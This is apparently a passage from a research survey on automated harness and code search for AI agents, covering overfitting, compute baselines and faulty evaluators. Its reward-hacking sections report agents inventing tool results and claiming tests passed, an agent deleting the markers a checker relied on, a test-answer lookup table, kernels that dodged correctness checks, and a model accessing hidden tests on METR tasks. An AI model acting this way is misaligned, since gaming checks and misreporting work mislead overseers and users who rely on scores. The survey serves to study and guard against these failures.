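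*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found this kind of bias in real searches. It compared scaffolds from ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and a control that asked a model for about 50 scaffolds and kept the best. The scaffolds helped a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, answer questions from a mathematics competition. The searches ran each scaffold three times on the 2024 questions, and the winning scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 points on the 2025 questions.

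The 2025 questions were probably harder, but a majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer over several attempts at each question, lost only about 5 points and beat every scaffold the searches picked. The winning scaffolds also scored lower when the researchers retested them ten times on the 2024 questions, a drop that harder questions can't explain. When the control retested its most promising scaffolds before choosing one, it found a scaffold that did about as well as a vote among ten answers.

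Reporting only the best of several searches has a similar effect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, had seven models improve AI systems and other software in 36 long tasks, with three runs per task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest model led the weakest by 0.237 when scores were averaged across runs, but by only 0.122 when only the best of the three runs counted. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but less reliably. The average is therefore more useful to someone who can do only one run.

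### HarnessOpt-Bench

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different AI models improve a harness when they can't see the final test. The model being tested, called the proposer, starts with a simple harness around a frozen model and can edit nearly all of it. It sees full results and traces on a development set of tasks, but only an average score on a validation set. It can go through each set four times, so it has to choose what to test. After it submits a final harness, a separate server runs that harness on the held-out test set.

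The researchers enforce these limits with what they call a trusted execution environment. The proposer works in a sandbox that doesn't contain the test tasks, the credentials for calling models or the software that enforces the budget, so it couldn't read the test set from there even if it ignored its instructions. All calls to models go through a gateway that allows only approved models and counts the tokens. The system also saves every version of the harness, so people can check later what the proposer did.

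Five models acted as proposers, trying to improve agents that answered questions from documents (OfficeQA), researched topics in a fixed collection of texts (BrowseComp-Plus), worked on a command line (Terminal-Bench) or handled general assistant tasks (GAIA). Each model worked in both a shared coding harness, OpenCode, and its developer's own coding harness, usually twice per task, for a total of 111 scored runs.

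Some starting harnesses left more room for improvement than others, so Ursekar and colleagues report normalized gain, the share of the available room that the proposer captured:

$$g = \frac{S(H^+) - S(H_0)}{1 - S(H_0)}$$

Here $S(H_0)$ is the starting harness's test score and $S(H^+)$ is the submitted harness's. On OfficeQA, the starting harness scored 0.341, leaving 0.659 to gain. Claude Opus 5 achieved a normalized gain of 0.63, so its harness scored 0.341 + 0.63 × 0.659, or about 0.756. The table shows the average gain for each model in the shared coding harness.

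| Proposer | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Claude Opus 5 was clearly the best proposer and GPT-5.6 Terra the worst, but the order of the three in between could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Two runs of the same setup sometimes gave very different results. For example, Kimi K3's two OfficeQA runs in OpenCode had gains of 0.23 and 0.59. Terra's gains on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench are too small to distinguish from zero.

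Changing the proposer's model shifted the gain by 0.142 on average, while changing its coding harness shifted it by 0.079. The developers' own harnesses had no consistent advantage over OpenCode. Newer models often produced larger gains. Over five successive GPT releases, the gain on OfficeQA rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Across five Claude Opus releases, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 but did not rise steadily.

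Most submitted harnesses scored lower on the test set than the best validation score available to their proposers. Either selection bias or a test set harder than the validation set would produce this pattern, and the data can't distinguish between them.

The starting harnesses were deliberately weak. The one for GAIA didn't work at all, so gain on GAIA is simply the final score. The researchers also ran the same frozen models in five off-the-shelf harnesses that nobody had tuned for this experiment. Converting the highest gain on each benchmark back into a score allows a comparison:

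| Benchmark | Starting harness | Best from search | Best off-the-shelf harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34.1% | 75.6% | 73.4% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46.2% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 24.1% | 46.1% | 60.7% |
| GAIA | 0% | 49% | 50.8% |

On three of the benchmarks, the difference between the last two columns is within the noise. On Terminal-Bench, the off-the-shelf harness scores almost 15 points higher. A developer who had only the starting harness would have done about as well or better by trying the five existing harnesses and keeping the best than by running the search. The experiment doesn't show how much a search could improve one of those harnesses.

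### Does it help to read traces?

The benchmark also recorded the proposers' actions. Proposers that used a larger share of them to read test output tended to achieve smaller gains, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.64 on the four benchmarks. The proposers requested detailed traces only 16 times, in 7 of the 111 runs. This seems to conflict with the Meta-Harness experiment, in which access to full traces raised the median candidate's score by 15 points.

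Both results can be true. Meta-Harness removed access and scores fell, which is direct evidence that access helped on that task. The correlations come from proposers that all had access and chose how much to read. A proposer might read more because it can't find the problem, in which case reading would correlate with low gains without causing them. Ursekar and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the result for each task was often enough to locate a failure, so reading the full trace wasn't worth the space it took up in the prompt.

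Proposers that tried changing more parts of the harness, such as the prompt, the tools and the turn limit, tended to do better on all four benchmarks. They also changed more code overall, so it's unclear whether the variety or the amount of change explains the better results.

HarnessOpt-Bench deals with overfitting by keeping the test set hidden. But it doesn't examine whether spending the same money on more attempts by the agent at each task would have produced a larger gain.

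### More attempts for the same money

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, giving every method five attempts per task. The simplest method made five independent attempts, and a second made five in a row, each revising the last. The third was a harness search system, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), which ran all the tasks once per round and then edited the harness they shared. A fourth rewrote the harness separately for each task.

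The researchers tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In one version, the methods had no access to the tasks' tests, so the model had to judge its own work. In the other, the methods could use the tests to guide changes and identify a correct solution. The table gives the average success rate across the three models.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
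|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt only | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive revisions | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Five rounds of search for a shared harness | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Five versions of a harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In both versions, searching for a shared harness did worse than trying again. Even with the tests, single attempts using the final harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, only about two percentage points more than with the starting harness.

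The right-hand column overstates how well the methods that make several attempts would do in practice, since someone with a new task usually has no hidden test to identify the correct attempt. Repeated attempts also use five times as much compute on every future task, whereas a good harness can be reused. Reuse only helps if the harness works on new tasks, so Wang and colleagues tested that too.

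The search used 45 training tasks from the benchmark, and scores on 10 validation tasks determined which harness to keep. On the 34 test tasks, the new harness gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average across the three models was 63.2% with both the old harness and the new one.

This is good evidence against a large gain from AHE in this setting, but not against a small one. The test has only 34 tasks, so each one is worth about three percentage points, and the experiment could easily miss a real improvement of that size. The search was also short, and choosing a harness with only 10 validation tasks is unreliable.

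The same researchers found much better results in games that an agent has to learn as it plays. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games without instructions, they compared an agent that made repeated revisions in a fixed harness with one that could rewrite its harness during the game, giving each 2,000 actions. The average score, which measures how efficiently an agent plays compared with people, rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that showed what had changed between two images of the game. In another set of games, the gains were 13% and 8.5%.

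These agents adapted their harness to each game and were scored on that same game. That is fair if the goal is to win the game, but it doesn't show whether the harness would be useful elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also didn't compare harness editing with independent attempts on these games, although independent attempts had done well on Terminal-Bench. The gain also depends on having room for improvement. The starting harness was a simplified version of one called VISTA, whose developers report perfect scores on all 25 of these games with the newer Claude Opus 5.

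### When a held-out test isn't enough

A held-out test can still mislead if its tasks share a quirk with the search set. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined finished harnesses for shortcuts that exploit such quirks. They used three search systems, Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt, to improve harnesses for 11 models on four benchmarks. SkillOpt edits only a written guide for the agent. The search score rose significantly in 21 of the 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search system they tested.

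The method splits each gain into three parts by testing two extra harnesses:

$$\Delta S = \underbrace{S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)}_{\text{extra computing}} + \underbrace{S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

$H_0$ is the starting harness and $\hat{H}$ is the final one. $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$ is the final harness with its benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts, and a person reviews its proposals. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the starting harness given as much compute per task as the final harness uses. For example, if the final harness calls the model ten times per task, the starting harness might get ten attempts and a majority vote.

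One Meta-Harness search raised a small model's score on LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics, by 51.4 points, or 18 more correct answers on a search set of 35 questions. Disabling the shortcuts removed about 14 of those 18 correct answers. Extra computing alone could account for about 2 more, and the remaining 2 or so might reflect a better harness.

In 21 of the 35 questions, one of the options was that another was correct but a stronger result could be proven, and that option was always the right answer. All three search systems discovered this shortcut, which also worked on the held-out questions because they had the same pattern. With one of the new harnesses, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions with such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

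On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, one final harness didn't use its model at all. It was a 503-line program with built-in rules about where to find objects and how to heat, cool or clean them, and it solved every task in the search set. The harnesses from these searches also scored almost perfectly on held-out tasks. Such a program may be enough for someone who only wants to play ALFWorld, but its score is very weak evidence about whether harness search makes models more capable.

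Across the 21 cases, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. Those averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Overfitting averaged about 85% of the gain on ALFWorld and LiveMath, which supplied 13 of the cases, and about 3% on the other two benchmarks. Extra computing explained much of the gain on one of those two, CREATE, which rewards long lists of varied, creative answers.

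Results on the fourth benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, look better for harness search. In the five significant cases, an average of about 90% of the gain remained after Ding and colleagues removed the shortcuts they detected. They treat this remainder as an upper limit on real improvement, because they may have missed some shortcuts. In two of the five cases, the whole gain remained, but the final harness still did worse than the starting one on held-out bugs.

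Choosing the winner by its score on separate validation tasks, a standard safeguard, improved the held-out result in 10 of 16 Meta-Harness searches and made it worse in the other 6.

### Simple searches do well too

A search method may find something useful and still be more complicated than necessary. Besides scaffolds, Gideoni and colleagues studied nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending \$20 on each method for each problem. Asking a model for many independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. A second simple method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

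This method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with a much smaller budget. It was far behind on others. For example, it found a way for 438 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, while AlphaEvolve reached 593. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so its results could change if the runs were repeated. But on a separate set of programming problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10.

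How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found a known solution to a circle-packing problem in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, and in one of three without them. On another problem, where lower is better, all the methods improved the known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated that problem, every method reached 0.3482.

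These results cast doubt on elaborate rules for choosing which programs to edit, but not on testing many programs, which the simple methods also do. Earlier attempts may still be useful, since a search that could read its history beat repeated prompting in the Meta-Harness control experiment. A proposer may learn more from a long harness with many interacting parts than from a short mathematical program.

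### Gains on unseen tasks

Some newer systems try to prevent overfitting during the search. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for the search and kept the other 450 for testing. Its system, HarnessCompass, rejects edits that mention a particular task, test or piece of the project's code. An edit has to state a general rule and when it applies, so that an agent can follow the rule in a project it has never seen.

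HarnessCompass also asks the agent where the harness hindered it, checks the answer against the trace, and develops code changes separately from changes to written guidance before merging them. With GPT-5.4, the success rate on the 450 unseen tasks rose from 51.6% with the starting harness to 60.4%, a gain of about 40 tasks that is unlikely to be luck in the final test. AHE reached 54.7%.

The ban on task-specific edits seems to have produced most of the gain. With that rule alone, the system scored 58.4% on unseen tasks. Adding the agent's feedback raised the score on the search tasks from 62% to 66% but lowered the score on unseen tasks to 55.8%, so the search score alone would have made the feedback look like an improvement. The final version, with separate development and merging, recovered the loss on unseen tasks.

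The HarnessCompass harness also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that the search hadn't used, raising its success rate on the 450 tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that their system needed 5 rounds while AHE needed 20, but each of its rounds tests three harnesses, so the saving is smaller than it sounds. The starting harness had only a shell tool and a short prompt, and the researchers didn't test what repeated attempts could achieve for the same money.

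Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tried to prevent overfitting by searching on five different benchmarks at once. The same frozen model did the tasks and then edited the harness it was running in, which began as 49 lines of code. After five rounds, Xu compared the old and new harnesses on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks:

| Model | Change in average score | 95% interval |
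|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.3 points | +1.4 to +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.0 points | +1.5 to +8.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.9 points | −2.0 to +6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −9.2 points | −13.8 to −4.8 |

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is an average of three separate searches that ended within a point of one another, so it doesn't depend on one lucky run.

GPT-5.6 Luna damaged its own harness by adding code that deleted older messages, sometimes including the user's request, to keep the conversation short. Its agents then kept searching for the lost information. Luna treated these searches as pointless repetition and deleted even more. The system accepted any new version that ran, without checking whether it scored higher than the old one, so nothing stopped the decline.

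Xu also tested Sol's new harness on five benchmarks not used in the search. The average score rose by 12.5 points, but nearly all of this came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness put the full output of every command into the prompt, so a large search could exceed the model's input limit and end the run. The new harness shortened the output. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

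Fixing the crash is a real improvement, but human engineers fixed it long ago. Sol's new harness scored 70.9% on these five benchmarks, while Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, scored 71.2%. As in HarnessOpt-Bench, the search roughly matched existing software without an engineer. That would be most useful for a new kind of agent that has no good harness yet.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree most on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Wang and colleagues found no average gain on held-out tasks, but Xu found a larger gain on this benchmark than on any other. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 67% to about 85%, and GLM-5.3's rose from 51% to 63%. Both experiments started with a minimal harness and had small test sets, with 34 tasks in one and 29 in the other.

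In HarnessOpt-Bench, the same model scored between 33% and 61% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, depending on which off-the-shelf harness it used. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation Wang's team suggests, that Terminal-Bench may not depend much on the harness. A more likely explanation is that the proposers differed in ability. Xu's stronger proposers were newer models than those in Wang's experiment, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna gained nothing on Terminal-Bench. The starting harnesses may also have had different faults. A search can gain a lot by fixing a serious fault, but much less once the remaining failures come from the model.

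### When a search is worth its cost

Only two of these studies compare harness search with extra computing at the same budget. Search did better in the games and in most of the SWE-bench cases, but the SWE-bench comparison used the same tasks as the search, so it may overstate the advantage. HarnessCompass and Xu's system improved results on unseen tasks, but neither paper reports how well the starting harness would have done if the same money had been spent on extra attempts.

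Whether a search is worth its cost also depends on how often people will use the harness. The HarnessFlow search cost around \$1,400, and each attempt at a bug cost about 17.5 cents. If the new harness did as well in one attempt as the old one did in five, it would save about 70 cents per bug, and the search would pay for itself after about 2,000 bugs.

That condition is easier to meet when nobody can tell which of the five attempts is right. On Terminal-Bench, five independent attempts raised the success rate by about 14 points when tests could identify a correct solution, but by only 4 when the model had to choose. So repeated attempts are probably the better choice for a team with good automatic tests and only a few hundred tasks. A search makes more sense for an agent that will do thousands of similar tasks whose results are hard to check, provided the developers can build a reliable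 test set for the search itself.

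## What goes wrong when the automatic test is faulty?

A faulty test gives high scores for something other than the intended task, and it may keep doing so on new tasks. Raising the measured score without doing the intended task any better is called evaluator exploitation, or reward hacking in many papers. When a search overfits, by contrast, the test is usually sound but there are too few tasks, so the winner's score falls when researchers try it on new ones.

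Suppose a team wants a faster program for sorting a list of a million numbers. Its evaluator times each candidate but never checks that the numbers come back in order. The starting program takes 100 milliseconds, and the fastest correct program the search could find would take 60. A program that returns the list unsorted takes 1 millisecond, so it gets the best score. Repeating the test on new lists doesn't help, because the program is just as fast on those.

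A longer search makes this outcome more likely. If each candidate has a chance $p$ of skipping the sorting, perhaps through an ordinary bug, the chance that at least one of $n$ candidates does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$, the chance is 1% for 10 candidates, about 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. A search through 5,000 candidates will therefore almost certainly return a program that doesn't sort, even though an engineer who tries ten versions will probably never learn that the test is faulty. The search also wastes much of its budget, because once that program is in the archive, no correct program can outscore it, and any rule that favors high scorers will keep choosing it as a parent.

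### Winning programs that didn't do the job

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop an agent from inventing tool results. When its prompt became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and its supposed output as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

The agent's code added markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the checker flagged it as imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, the first for showing no sign of invented results and the second for using real tools throughout.

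After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting invented output from the model's text. Another got a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. The checker then had nothing to find, and the model could go on inventing results. The removal is visible in the edit to the agent's code but not in the score. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they say that exploitation was more frequent when the code was visible.

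In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searches for faster kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. A Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that a memory fault in the evaluation code had let them avoid the correctness check (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*).

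Sakana confirmed the fault in a statement printed in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company apologized, said it had found other exploits, and promised to revise its results. The address of the original announcement now leads to the abstract of the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which doesn't repeat the claim.

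The full version of that paper, by Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), shows how much a faulty benchmark can inflate results. Their search produced an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from KernelBench, but 1.49 times without the tasks that had exploitable faults. Some tasks included redundant operations that a kernel could skip, and others had correct outputs so small that a wrong answer could pass as a rounding error. A few kernels appeared to run 50 to 120 times as fast. A single false result of 120 among 200 tasks raises the average by about 0.6, so a few bad tasks can account for most of a high average. On the team's own, stricter benchmark, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

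*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a search discarding real work. Coding agents were asked to build 30 large programs, such as a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, mostly for single features, while a hidden set used the same features in combination. On the C compiler task, an early candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it had the higher visible score.

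This case is also an extreme form of overfitting, which is why hidden tests exposed it. Such tests wouldn't expose every shortcut. For example, the searches run by Ding and colleagues wrote a hint about LiveMath answers into their harnesses. The hint also worked on held-out questions, and the researchers found it by examining the code.

### Does more searching make it worse?

In the invented sorting example, a longer search is more likely to end badly. An earlier paper from Zhao's group, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, looked for the same trend in real searches. The agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels and could see only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers separately measured whether the kernel sped up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks in which the kernel ran faster by itself but did not speed up training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to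 57.8% after 100.

Not all of this is exploitation, because the paper's count includes kernels that are correct and truly faster but make up too little of a training run to matter. The paper also doesn't explain why its overall rate, 73.8%, is higher than the rate at the last step, so the upward trend is easier to trust than the exact level. Even so, most of these kernels would have been useless to a team that wanted faster training.

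The SpecBench results are more mixed. More searching never eliminated the gap between visible and hidden test scores. The typical gap grew late in the run with two of the three search methods and stayed roughly flat with the third. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, although their inspection found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't find columns from a joined table.

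A test can also mislead even when the AI takes no shortcut. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of over 900 test programs, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so a compiler could pass it without being able to detect errors.

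However, some evidence suggests that self-improvement need not make agents more inclined to exploit their tests. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that later agents in a self-improving line exploited kernel tests less often than earlier ones, although the search had not selected agents on kernel tasks. The experiment also kept the score used to select agents separate from the score the agents tried to raise. The paper doesn't establish which of the agents' rewrites caused the change. The result concerns how agents behave on new tasks, so a long search could still find more faults in one fixed test.

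### Tests that reject correct answers

Many of the harness searches, including those with the Darwin Gödel Machine and HarnessFlow, used SWE-bench Verified for scoring. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had helped create this benchmark, advised developers to stop using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

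In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. For one of these problems, the tests covered three bugs, but the description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because they were hard for its model. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark of 500. The true share is higher if any of the other 362 problems have faults.

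If every harness fails a broken problem, the measured differences between harnesses shrink, but their ranking doesn't change. With 16% of the problems impossible, a gain of 10 points on the rest would appear as 8.4. But some models can pass a broken test by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't state, and that appeared in the software's later release notes. A search could then select a harness that helps the model recall old fixes over one that helps it diagnose bugs.

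OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers counted 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about one person's audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Unsolvable tasks are a narrower category than broken ones, since a solvable task can also have a bad test.

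Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro let wrong answers through. The engineers judged weak tests, which can pass an incomplete fix, to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The published scores also suggest that models pass many broken tasks. The leading model passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed 19.7%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 7.7% of all tasks despite their faults, and the engineers' count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 14.4%. Weak tests could explain part of this, and lucky guesses or memory could explain the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' recorded history.

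### One model, three scores

Even when assessors catch a model exploiting a test, they still have to decide how to score the attempt. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, for example by accessing hidden tests or source code containing the expected answer.

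| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but that could underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not existed. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

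METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading systems, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the proposer in several recent harness searches. METR's result is a good reason to look at more than the scores when such a model writes the candidates. The result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the tests in those searches, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

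### What each remedy can catch

Researchers can protect a search from a faulty test in several ways, each of which works against different faults. The table shows how four of them apply to the cases above.

| Remedy | Unsorted list | Removed markers | Lookup-table compiler | Kernels that avoided the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence check | Catches it | Doesn't apply | Impractical | Catches them |
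| Correctness tests on fresh inputs | Catch it | Miss it | Catch it | Miss them if the check is still avoidable |
| Evaluator that candidates can't alter | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches them |
| Reading the winning code | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Caught some |

An equivalence check proves that two designs give the same output for every possible input. This suits digital circuits, which have an exact correct output. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. For two 32-bit numbers there are about 18 quintillion, so engineers need a mathematical proof instead. Either method would catch an error that appears on a single input. But an equivalence check doesn't measure speed or power use, and a design that copied a mistake in the original would pass.

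Few other candidates can be compared so strictly. A faster kernel may add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently, so its evaluator has to accept small deviations. A bug-fixing harness has no single correct output to compare with, because programmers can fix the same bug in many ways.

Correctness tests on fresh inputs are the most widely useful of the four. In the sorting example, checking that the numbers are in order would remove the fault. The stricter benchmark by Lange and colleagues varies the input sizes and starting values, so a kernel that works in only one situation fails. However, fresh inputs reveal only the kinds of error the test looks for. Testing the C compiler on another thousand valid programs would not have shown that it accepted invalid ones.

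Adding more kinds of test helps on some tasks but not others. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined several features, the gap on a database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25. They think the agent had lacked a clear signal on the database task, but couldn't satisfy all the tests at once on the compiler task.

Keeping the evaluator where the proposer can't edit it prevents tampering. Ursekar and colleagues did this by keeping their test tasks on a separate server. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent could defeat the checker because it was allowed to edit the code that wrote the markers. Moving that code outside the agent would have closed this loophole. The candidate also has to be isolated while it runs, since Sakana's kernels got around the check during testing. Isolation doesn't help in the sorting example, where the unsorted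 program wins without tampering with the evaluator.

Reading the winning code can catch faults that nobody thought to test for. A person who opened the 2,900-line compiler would quickly see that it contained stored answers. Reviewers can also start with results that look too good. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* adds guidance on judging whether a claimed speed is plausible. For instance, a chip can read only so much memory per second, so a kernel that seems to finish before the chip could have read the necessary data has probably skipped some of the work.

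Software can do part of the reading. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a review of Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the review started with the fastest kernel marked as correct and moved to the next fastest whenever a kernel failed the check for exploits. This focuses the review on the kernels that a search would return.

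Models are less reliable as the only reviewers. Lange and colleagues used models to detect ordinary errors in kernels and tested them on small sets of 30 kernels. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. That is accurate enough to decide which kernels to test first, but a single missed exploit can lead a search to pick the wrong winner.

Asking an agent to review its own search is even less dependable. In the earlier experiments by Zhao's group, a self-review after each improvement lowered the rate of gains that didn't carry over from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernel tasks, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithm problems.

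Human review takes a lot of work, and it can fail too. Three experts had already checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. The 2026 audit needed at least 828 further reviews to cover just over a quarter of the benchmark.

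## How can code search come to change model weights?

A search can leave its own model frozen and still affect the weights of another model, or of the same model later. It can make training more efficient, change the training code, produce training data, or include weight updates in the search loop. The table lists these routes from least to most direct.

| Route | What the loop edits | Who starts the training run | Which model changes |
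|---|---|---|---|
| Faster infrastructure | Kernels and other supporting code | The developer's staff | A later large model |
| Training code | Architecture, data selection or learning algorithm | The loop for small test models, people for a large one | The test models, and perhaps a later large one |
| Traces as training data | The harness | Whoever decides to train on the traces | A later model, or the one that produced the traces |
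| Joint updates | The harness and the weights | The loop | The model doing the tasks, which in some systems also writes the harness edits |

### Cheaper training

An example of the first route is AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The rule didn't change the calculation, so it would affect the weights mainly if Google used the saved time for more training. Gemini models wrote the code edits and later Gemini models can benefit from them, but Google's staff decide what to train and when.

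A saving of 1% is small compared with the usual pace of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, and at that rate a 1% saving takes four days. The comparison may understate AlphaEvolve's result a little, since it is probably easier to speed up the training of a small, old model than a large run that experts have already tuned. Still, infrastructure search would need to find many more 1% savings to change the overall pace much.

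### Search over training code

To test a change to training code, a search has to train a model with the changed code. Training a large model for every candidate would cost far too much, so researchers use small models and hope that the improvements carry over to large ones.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a code repository from 2026, lets an agent start its own training runs on a single GPU to experiment with the training of nanochat, his small chatbot project. Weng uses it as a clean example of a workflow in which an agent plans a change, tries it, looks at the result and tries again. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) lists autoresearch among the systems that edit neither their harness nor their weights. That description refers to the agent, which stays the same while nanochat's weights change from one experiment to the next.

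*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) searched over architecture, data selection and learning algorithms. Its loop is much like AlphaEvolve's, with two additions. The model that writes the programs also gets relevant notes from research papers, and another component condenses each experiment's logs into a report for later rounds. One such experiment can take tens to hundreds of hours of GPU time, so the notes are meant to keep the search from repeating well-known mistakes.

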